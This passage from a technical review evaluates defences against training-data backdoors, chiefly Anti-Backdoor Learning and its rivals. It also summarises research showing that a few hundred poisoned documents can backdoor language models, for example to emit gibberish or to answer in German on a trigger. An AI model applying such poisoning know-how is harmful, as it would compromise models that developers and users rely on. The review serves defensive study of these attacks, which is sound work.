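With half of the data poisoned, ABL still removed most of each backdoor, but clean accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than in the undefended models. At 70%, it failed against Blend and the input-aware attack. Li and colleagues reply that nobody should train on such a dataset. If the model keeps training on the retained data, the defence should weaken somewhat as the poisoning rate rises, because under the GGA objective the ascent has about eleven times the pull of the missed poison at 10%, but only twice at 50% and 1.4 times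 at 70%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets hardly recovered.

When Li and colleagues isolated more suspects, raising the isolation rate from 1% towards 20%, the attack success rate fell further, but clean accuracy also fell because the ascent covered more images. They found that rates below 5% worked reasonably well. The trade-off gets worse if the suspects are mostly clean, since ascent then mainly unlearns the ordinary task.

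### Is ascent better than discarding the suspects?

A defender could instead delete the suspect set or change its labels. Li and colleagues compared ABL with ten such alternatives on CIFAR-10, using BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. They isolated 20% of the data in the main comparison, because most of the alternatives fail with 1%, and repeated the test at 1% in the appendix. The table gives the ASR after unlearning for some of the methods.

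| Method | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the suspects' pixels | 57.5% | 100% |
| Shuffle the suspects' labels | 30.2% | 99.98% |
| Smooth the suspects' labels | 99.8% | 100% |
| Relabel the suspects with a model trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
| Discard the suspects and fine-tune all layers | 99.1% | 100% |
| Discard the suspects and retrain from scratch | 11.2% | 100% |
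| ABL | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The right-hand column gives the strongest evidence for ascent. Discarding the suspect samples leaves more than enough poison to plant the backdoor again. Shuffling their labels also achieves almost nothing, although Li and colleagues had suggested that it could easily break the link to the target class. Only ascent succeeded in using a small sample of the poison to protect the model against the rest.

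The left-hand column, for 20% isolation, is harder to trust. It lists an ASR of 3.04% and a clean accuracy of 86.11% for ABL, the same figures as at 1% isolation. At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least half of a 20% suspect set must be clean, so ascent would act on 5,000 or more clean images, which reduced accuracy in the isolation-rate experiment. The matching figures suggest that Li and colleagues placed ABL's result for 1% isolation beside the alternatives' results for 20%. Even so, retraining from scratch reached an ASR of 11.2% and a clean accuracy of 86.0%, almost the same accuracy as ABL. A defender who can isolate nearly all the poison may therefore have little need for ascent.

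### Later evidence that ascent overshoots

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested ascent for a related purpose, deleting the influence of chosen training samples. They used small networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 models retrained without the samples. They tried ascent alone and ascent alternating with descent on the retained data, under many settings, and most runs either did almost nothing or broke the model. When the task was to forget just ten random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to work, but only with the right learning rate and when stopped at the right moment. They argue that choosing such a run afterwards gives a false impression of success, because a defender has no retrained model to compare with.

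One objection to gradient ascent is that the samples to forget are statistically similar to those to keep. A network that never saw a particular cat photograph would usually still recognise the cat, so raising the loss on that photograph moves the network away from one retrained without it. The objection is weaker for a falsely labelled poisoned image, because a clean model would give the attacker's label a low probability. It applies fully to clean-label poison, where ascent pushes the network away from the correct label. Yet ABL kept a clean accuracy of 88–89% against the clean-label attacks SIG and CL, so any such damage was too small to show in those results.

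*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) found ascent both effective and fragile in much larger models, using CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image–caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned with captions containing the word "banana". They then ran ascent on 1,500 other examples carrying the true trigger. In the smaller of two CLIP models, the ASR fell from 84.5% to 8.0% for BadNets, from 99.7% to 0.01% for Blend and from 93.1% to 0.04% for WaNet. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 2.6 points.

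One or two epochs of ascent gave these good results, but continuing past the best point often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy. Ascent did worse when Abdelraheem and colleagues replaced the true trigger with a reconstructed one, which is all that a defender without triggered samples would have. It then often removed the backdoor only with a large loss of clean accuracy. When they stopped ascent at a set minimum clean accuracy, the remaining ASRs were 8.3% for BadNets, 76.4% for Blend and 35.7% for WaNet.

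Their own method, TBAR, starts by doing the opposite of unlearning. It fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered examples so that the backdoor becomes stronger, records how the parameters changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model:

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the backdoored parameters, $\theta_{b+t}$ the parameters after the extra fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ a number the defender picks by checking accuracy on a validation set. With the same stopping rule and reconstructed triggers, TBAR left an ASR below 1% for all three attacks. Both methods did worse against BadNets on the larger CLIP model, where ascent left an ASR of 49.3% and TBAR left 15.3%.

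With plain gradient steps, one step of ascent is identical to one step of fine-tuning followed by subtraction with $\alpha = 1$. With further steps, ascent keeps recalculating its direction while its gradient grows. TBAR's fine-tuning is a descent, so its gradient shrinks and it produces one modest change that the defender can scale. Abdelraheem and colleagues also attribute TBAR's stability to its fixed direction.

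Their comparison may somewhat understate how well ascent works, because ascent ran with the training settings chosen for TBAR. The setup also differs from ABL's, since they began with a finished model and every example in their main test carried the trigger, whereas ABL has to find its examples in the training data. The sensitivity to the stopping point likely applies to ABL too, since it follows from the loss.

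### Can a bounded loss replace ascent?

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that ascent makes training diverge and propose a loss with a fixed target. Their defence, ABCS, selects a mostly clean part of the data and trains a new model on it. During selection it repeatedly unlearns some samples by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, z, \theta) + \sum_j (\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2$$

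where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second is a weight penalty, which grows as the parameters $\theta$ move away from their values $\theta^*$ before the unlearning step. The first is a cross-entropy loss with a smoothed label $z$, which spreads the target probability over all the classes. Zhao and Wressnegger use a smoothing factor of 0.9, which on CIFAR-10 gives the original label a target of 0.19 and each of the other nine classes 0.09. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value.

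With a smoothed label, the slope of the loss with respect to the label's logit is *p* − 0.19, which is zero when *p*, the model's probability for that label, reaches the target of 0.19. The table compares how strongly ascent and smoothing push that logit down, leaving out the weight penalty and the factor $\lambda$.

| Probability on the label | Push under ascent | Push under smoothing |
|---|---|---|
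| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.18 (upwards) |

Smoothing produces its largest gradients on confident predictions, where gradient ascent produces very small ones, and it stops at a known point. It still needs tuning. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, too little smoothing or too small a $\lambda$ left poisoned samples in the selected data and raised the final attack success rate (ASR), particularly with WaNet.

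This loss can't simply replace ascent in ABL, because ABCS applies it to different samples. ABCS unlearns the samples the model is most uncertain about, which are mostly clean, so that they stand out more from the poison. It then trains a new model from scratch, so any damage from unlearning doesn't carry over. On a poisoned sample, a target of 0.19 for the attacker's class and 0.09 for each other class would still make the attacker's class the most likely prediction, and the backdoor would still work. Li and colleagues' test of label smoothing on isolated suspects is consistent with this, as it left an ASR of at least 99.8%.

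Di and colleagues change the labels in a way that suits samples the model should get wrong. They keep ascent on the original label but add descent towards all the other classes, so that the model has equally low confidence in each of them. This could counter trigger shifting, because no single class would receive all the probability taken from the target. But they designed the method for deleting ordinary training data, and the loss on the original label still has no upper limit.

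## Are poisoned samples really learned first?

ABL can isolate poisoned samples by their loss only if the model learns them before most of the clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still lists a faster fall in poisoned samples' loss among the insights behind training-time defences. The evidence for this faster fall is good for some attacks and poor for others.

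### The argument, step by step

The reasoning of Li and colleagues has four steps:

1. An attack works only if the model finds the trigger easy to learn.
2. The trigger is easier to learn than the content of clean images.
3. Training fits easy patterns before hard ones.
4. The samples with the lowest loss early in training are therefore mostly poisoned.

The first step of the argument doesn't establish that poisoned samples are learned first. The attacker only needs the model to learn the trigger by the end of training, which may be the hundredth epoch. A trigger can meet that requirement and still take longer to learn than a typical clean image, such as a photograph of a ship.

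The second step depends on the clean data as well as the trigger. Some clean images are very easy to learn, and an attacker can make the label depend on both the image's content and the trigger. The third step leaves out the number of samples, but a model also learns a pattern faster when more samples contain it. The fourth step applies a claim about averages to individual samples. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, some clean samples end training with a loss as low as that of poisoned ones, although most low-loss samples are poisoned.

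### Evidence that models absorb backdoors quickly

The best direct evidence is still from Li and colleagues, who plotted loss curves for nine attacks and found that the loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in every case. They also concluded that stronger attacks are learned faster, citing feature collision, an attack that computes its poisoned images by optimisation. It was the weakest of the nine, with an ASR of 88.5%, and one of the three learned most slowly. But the other two, SIG and the latent backdoor attack, had ASRs above 99%, so the attacks that were learned slowly weren't always weak.

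The curves also leave out the composite attack, against which ABL later did worst on CIFAR-10. Every run used a 10% poisoning rate and no data augmentation, such as random cropping or flipping.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured something slightly different, namely how much weight a model must give the poisoned samples before it learns the backdoor. They trained classifiers to minimise

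$$L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}},w)+\beta\,L(\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{tr}},w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where $w$ are the parameters, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the clean training samples and $\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the poisoned ones. The last term is a penalty on complexity, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the model simpler. At $\beta = 0$ the model ignores the poison, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives the poison full weight. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$. If the curve drops steeply near zero, even a little attention to the poison is enough to plant the backdoor.

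The curves became steeper with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, or a more flexible model. This supports the first step of the argument, because the changes that make an attack more effective also make it easier to learn. The result doesn't test the third step, because each point on a curve comes from a fully trained model and $\beta$ doesn't measure training time.

Cinà and colleagues also summarised each curve by its slope at $\beta = 0$, rescaled so that 0 means no learning and 1 means extremely fast learning. For neural networks, this slope was a poor predictor of the attack's success. When they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, for ten epochs on ten classes of photographs, the slope was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the ASR rose from 41.6% to 88.0%.

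One of their findings goes against the idea that the backdoor is the simpler task. With some settings, simpler classifiers such as support vector machines reached high clean accuracy but the backdoor failed. Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the trigger, and a strong complexity penalty keeps the weights small. The clean task was unusually easy, with only two classes and, for the photographs, features from a pretrained network. Even so, the result shows that the clean data also affects which task is easier.

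Theoretical work supports this. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier result that a backdoor needs spare capacity, meaning the model can memorise more than its ordinary task requires. Large networks usually have plenty of spare capacity.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives how strong a trigger must be in a simplified model with a single neuron. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the trigger and $\pi$ the poisoned share of the data. The strength needed for a successful attack follows

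$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

With fixed features, an attacker who cuts the poison to one sixteenth needs a trigger four times as strong. If the neuron can learn its own features, it forms a trigger detector, and a trigger twice as strong is enough. Halving the trigger's strength in this second case therefore requires sixteen times as much poison. This agrees with Li and colleagues that a weaker trigger needs more poison. However, the formulas describe only the trained model, so they don't show whether it learned the backdoor first.

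### When poisoned samples are slower

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the training loss on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blend and SIG at several poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most runs the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger. The exceptions were some BadNets runs, where the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples, yet the finished model had a high ASR.

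This is a problem for the argument, because BadNets is the standard example of a simple trigger. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation is the cause, since a random crop can shift a small patch or cut it off. That would also explain why their results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who used no augmentation when plotting their curves or during ABL's isolation stage. If this explanation is right, a defender who leaves augmentation on during isolation may lose the signal that ABL needs.

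Wu and colleagues then examined the gradients under the Blend attack, which show how each sample would change the model's parameters. For each parameter, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean of its gradient across samples divided by the variance. The ratio is high when most samples push the parameter in the same direction. It was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate, particularly in early epochs. They attribute this to every poisoned sample pushing the model towards the same target class, while clean samples push it towards ten different classes. The gradients of poisoned samples were also larger.

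These measurements explain why models learn poisoned samples quickly in some cases and slowly in others. Each poisoned sample affects the model's updates strongly and in nearly the same direction as the others, but their total effect also depends on how many there are. Wu and colleagues found that at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned samples were too few to dominate the updates. They also counted how often the model forgot a training sample, meaning that it classified the sample as labelled in one epoch but not in the next. The model forgot poisoned samples less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough.

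The effect on isolation can be abrupt. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 of the samples that ABL isolated were poisoned when the poison rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. The 10% result may overstate how well ABL works. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if the 10% refers to the whole training set, every image in the target class carried the trigger, and any sample isolated from that class was bound to be poisoned.

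An attacker can also slow the learning of poisoned samples by assigning triggered images to several target classes instead of one. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found that poisoned loss fell rapidly only when X, the number of target classes, was 1. This speed advantage faded as X grew, and with ten target classes the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss.

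A likely reason is that, as with Adaptive-Blend, the trigger alone no longer determines the label. If the attacker relabels triggered cats as dogs and triggered ships as lorries, the model has to recognise the cat or the ship before it can apply the rule, so it can hardly learn the backdoor before the clean task. Li and colleagues did not know how to build this kind of attack in 2021, but the attacker only has to choose the labels. The drawback for the attacker is that the trigger no longer sends every image to the same class.

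*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports another way the backdoor depends on the clean task. Models sometimes failed to learn the backdoor when fine-tuned on only a small set of poisoned examples, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier.

Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. If every example has the trigger and the attacker's label, the model can fit them by giving that label whether or not the trigger is present. Clean examples rule this out and leave the trigger as the feature that predicts the attacker's label. A low loss on poisoned examples therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to use the trigger.

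### Easy and hard backdoors

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, also compared how quickly poisoned and clean samples are learned under BadNets. With 10% poison, the loss on poisoned samples was clearly lower than on clean ones during the first 20 epochs. With 1%, the gap disappeared. They proposed a different test, which still separated the two groups at 1%.

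The test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Zhao and Wressnegger first train a model on all the data, so that it learns any backdoor. They then alter each training image in five steps, each time moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. No pixel may change by more than 2 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. This flips the model's prediction for most clean images. An image with a strong trigger, such as a BadNets patch, usually keeps its prediction because the model relies heavily on the trigger.

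This divides backdoors into two categories. Category A includes BadNets, Trojan, the input-aware attack and a clean-label attack with a patch. Its poisoned samples resist the changes and are easy to pick out. Category B includes Blend, WaNet and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. The triggers in Category B are mixed with the image's ordinary features, and the poisoned samples resist the changes no more than clean ones do.

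The defence built on this test, A-ABL, discards the resistant samples and trains a new model on the rest. It does not try to find the Category B samples. Instead, it uses adversarial training, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{vul}}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{vul}}$ contains the samples that gave way and $\delta$ is a change of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. For each image, training first looks for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. A model can't rely on a faint trigger if these changes keep disrupting it.

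The two stages compensate for each other's weaknesses. One discards samples whose trigger survives a change of 2 levels, and any remaining trigger has to survive changes of up to 8 levels during training. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Most attacks started with 10% of the training samples poisoned, and the clean-label attack started with half of the target class poisoned.

| Attack | Poison left after discarding | ASR, ordinary training on the rest | ASR, adversarial training on all data | ASR, A-ABL |
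|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Input-aware | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 10.0% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 10.5% | 100% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 11.5% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Discarding samples did nothing against Blend, SSBA and WaNet, and adversarial training alone did nothing against the other four. Stopping the input-aware attack required both methods. The filter removed nearly all of that attack's poisoned images, but the roughly 130 that remained were enough to plant the backdoor under ordinary training.

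A-ABL therefore suppresses the backdoor in the three Category B attacks while leaving almost all the poison in the training set. Its clean accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 93–94% for ordinary training on the same retained samples. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so this loss is acceptable to a developer who wants protection against adversarial examples anyway. The model classified about 47% of images correctly under an adversarial attack.

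A backdoor's category also depends on the dataset. On traffic signs, discarding the resistant samples cut SSBA's poisoning rate from 10% to 2.6%. Many of its poisoned samples therefore behaved like those of an easy backdoor.

### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues give two examples in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* of why every defence needs assumptions. The simpler one uses ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a classifier label the photograph "tennis ball". By most definitions the ball is a trigger, even though nobody has tampered with the training data.

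They also built a natural-looking attack by pasting computer-generated hats onto training photographs of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of another class pushed the model towards "cat".

Suppose one dataset contains cats in hats because an attacker put them there, and an identical one contains them because some owners dress up their cats. A detector that uses only the data must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Detection may still be possible with outside knowledge, such as a record of which supplier provided which images.

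Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions behind existing defences and find that each can fail. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Another assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones, but a well-made clean-label attack can violate this. The assumption that models learn poisoned samples first can also fail, because a model might learn a simple natural feature as early as a trigger.

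### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a red square. Suppose that someone trains many models on random subsets of the data, and let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on an image with the feature when the subset contains exactly $k$ other images that have it. The output here is the margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength of the feature is then

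$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. Pictures of a rare dog breed have a strong feature, because each new one noticeably improves the model on that breed. Grass is a weak feature. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of $k$, the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature that occurs in equally many images.

The justification is the attack's success. With no poisoned samples, the model should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, so $g$ starts low. After a successful attack $g$ is high, so it must have risen steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

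To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which predict a model's output on one image from the list of training images it saw:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')] \approx \mathbf{1}_{S'}^{\top} w_z$$

Here $f(z;S')$ is the output on image $z$ after training on the subset $S'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is a list with a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for each of the others. The weights $w_z$ estimate how much each training image raises the output on $z$. Poisoned images should raise the output on one another because each teaches the model the same trigger, so the method looks for a group of images with unusually large weights on one another.

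Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best-scoring group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is strong enough and the datamodels are accurate enough. Finding this group exactly is impractical on a real dataset, and the defender doesn't know its size, so their method starts from random groups of several sizes and keeps swapping images in and out while the score improves. The images that appear most often in the final groups get the highest suspicion scores, and the defender usually removes the top 10% before retraining.

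The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. After the defence, the models classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The triggers were small marks, including a single black pixel and a 3×3 square, so the tests don't show how well the method works against a faint pattern over the whole image.

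The assumption failed in one of the eight settings. With 5% poison, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the model had already learned the trigger so well that adding one more made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths barely separated poisoned from clean images, scoring 60.9%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99.3%.

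The justification has a gap because a successful attack guarantees only that $g$ rises steeply at some value of $k$, and the defender has to choose $k$ before measuring $g$. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to trust.

The method also takes a great deal of computation, as each setting required training 100,000 models. Inverse self-paced learning, a rival method from 2021, was slightly more accurate on both clean and triggered images in six of the eight settings. It did worse against the two simpler clean-label attacks, classifying only 71.3% of triggered images correctly in one of them, compared with 84.7% for the datamodel method.

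### Protection without detection

Khaddaj and colleagues also describe a defence by Levine and Feizi that does not need to identify poisoned samples. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class leads by more than 2*m* votes, no set of *m* poisoned samples can overturn the result, regardless of what their trigger looks like or how quickly the models learn it.

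The guarantee assumes that each model can learn the task well from a small part of the data. Many useful features appear in only a few images, so most of the models are never trained on them. Accuracy therefore drops significantly, and the guarantee covers only a very small number of poisoned samples.

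## What happens when few samples are poisoned, or none?

Li and colleagues set ABL to isolate 1% of the training set, assuming that the poisoning rate is much higher. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't check that assumption.

### The arithmetic of a fixed isolation rate

The table shows what ABL's 500 suspect images from CIFAR-10 would contain in the best case, where every poisoned image has a lower loss than every clean one.

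| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned suspects, at most | Clean suspects, at least | Poisoned images missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 500 | 1% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 50 | 450 | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 500 | 0 |

When the poisoning rate is below the isolation rate, the precision of the suspect set can't exceed the poisoning rate divided by the isolation rate. For example, if 50 images are poisoned and 500 are isolated, precision is at most 10%.

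Discarding the suspects would do little harm, since the 450 clean images among them are less than 1% of the data. ABL instead runs gradient ascent on all the suspects. The 450 are the clean images with the lowest loss, so the ascent pushes the model away from correct labels it has learned well. The 50 poisoned images may still be enough to unlearn the backdoor, but they are only a tenth of the images whose average loss the ascent maximises, and raising the loss on the rest works against the ordinary task.

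Real rankings can be much worse than this best case. In the clean-label attack that Wu and colleagues ran at a 5% poisoning rate, all 500 samples that ABL flagged as suspect were clean.

### ABL with 1% of the data poisoned

Li and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 with isolation and poisoning rates of 1%. The last column repeats their results for 10% poison.

| Attack | ASR without defence, 1% poison | ASR after ABL, 1% poison | ASR after ABL, 10% poison |
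|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | 97.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Blend | 99.5% | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Input-aware | 99.9% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| SIG | 62.1% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| CL | 54.4% | 0% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was between 84.4% and 88.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. ABL therefore did at least as well with a tenth as many poisoned images, as Li and colleagues say they expected. One likely reason is that the 500 suspect images can now include all the poisoned ones, leaving none to reinforce the backdoor.

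The paper doesn't report the precision of the suspect set in this test. When the isolation rate equals the poisoning rate, each clean image in the suspect set leaves one poisoned image in the retained data. The low attack success rates suggest that isolation worked well, even though the loss gap it relies on narrows when few samples are poisoned.

The test also goes no lower than the poisoning rate at which there are just enough poisoned images to make up all the suspects. Li and colleagues note that Trojan and the input-aware attack can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. At least 80% of ABL's suspects would then be clean.

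Poisoning fewer samples doesn't always help the attacker. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Against most defences that filter samples, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, the ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the filters missed more poisoned samples. Against defences that fine-tune a finished model on clean data, the ASR rose at first and then fell sharply, so the attacker did best at a medium rate.

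Some attacks also fail without any defence when few samples are poisoned. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoning a tenth of the target class gave SIG an attack success rate of 48.2% and CL only 1.8%. An attacker who poisons few samples may need to choose them carefully. Wu and colleagues compared four methods of choosing which images to poison and found that the method mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

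### What do the defences cost on clean data?

If most untrusted datasets are clean, the drawback of a defence that developers will encounter most often is lower accuracy on clean data.

Li and colleagues found that ABL reduced accuracy only slightly when no samples were poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, it reached 88.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for ordinary training. It lost 1.5 percentage points on traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. They also suggested that ABL could help on clean data by preventing the model from overfitting to very easy samples.

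In July 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger reported a much larger loss. They ran six defences on three unpoisoned datasets, averaging five runs per method on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and three on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.64% | 98.36% | 62.22% |
| ABL | 83.42% | 91.79% | 37.46% |
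| DBD | 92.32% | 93.38% | 51.81% |
| CBD | 92.90% | 80.54% | 51.00% |
| V&B | 94.16% | 92.50% | 58.87% |
| HARVEY | 93.80% | 97.95% | 60.86% |
| ABCS | 94.77% | 98.12% | 61.19% |

DBD splits the data in half and ignores the labels of one half. CBD trains a backdoored model first, then a second model that should share as little as possible with it. V&B uses a backdoored model to pick out suspect samples and then trains a clean model on the rest.

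ABL lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on Tiny-ImageNet. Only HARVEY and ABCS stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary training on all three datasets. Zhao and Wressnegger designed both and ran the rival methods with default settings, so the rivals might do better with tuning. For CBD, however, they tried several lengths for the first stage and kept the result with the highest accuracy.

Most of ABL's accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 probably comes from unlearning clean images. When Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5% of the dataset with BadNets or the input-aware attack, ABL removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy at about 93%. With no poisoned samples, accuracy was more than nine points lower.

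On Tiny-ImageNet there must be another cause as well. ABL reached only 47.1% accuracy there even when it completely removed a BadNets backdoor, about 15 points below the undefended model. Li and colleagues chose ABL's settings using datasets with 10 to 43 classes, and those settings may be poorly suited to a 200-class problem.

It is harder to explain why Li and colleagues saw a loss of only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. They used a smaller network, and they used data augmentation for ABL but not for the model they compared it with. The two groups may also have run the ascent differently, since Zhao and Wressnegger applied it only to the suspect samples, with nothing to maintain clean accuracy.

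Abad and colleagues also found measurable effects on performance when there was no attack, so the problem is not specific to ABL.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

All of these experiments measure poison as a share of the data, which can make attacks on language models look harder than they are. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of it would have to plant an enormous number of documents.

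Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran each setup three times, which made 72 models.

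The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

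The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoning rate was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model it was 0.0035%.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They repeated this test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and also gave that model a backdoor that made it answer in German. The German backdoor reached an ASR above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

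They fitted a formula to the German results, with $k$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 100%. According to the formula, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR of 80% by only about five. The predicted number, 32 to 37, is well below the 50 to 90 observed, so the formula is more useful for the trend than for exact values. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

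The number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the amount of data changes, but it can vary with other training conditions. In the German experiment with 1,000 samples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The order of the data mattered too, and a long run of clean fine-tuning after the poison brought the ASR of the Llama backdoor close to zero. The backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more samples.

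### What would a fixed rate remove?

Suppose an attacker plants 90 poisoned samples, the top of the range for the German backdoor, and a defender with a perfect ranking isolates 1% of the fine-tuning data.

| Size of dataset | Poisoning rate | Samples isolated | Clean samples isolated | Poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,000 | 910 | 0 |

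The same attack and isolation rate lead to opposite errors in the smallest and largest datasets. In the smallest, discarding the suspects leaves 80 poisoned samples, which may be enough to plant the backdoor. In the largest, 91% of the suspects are clean.

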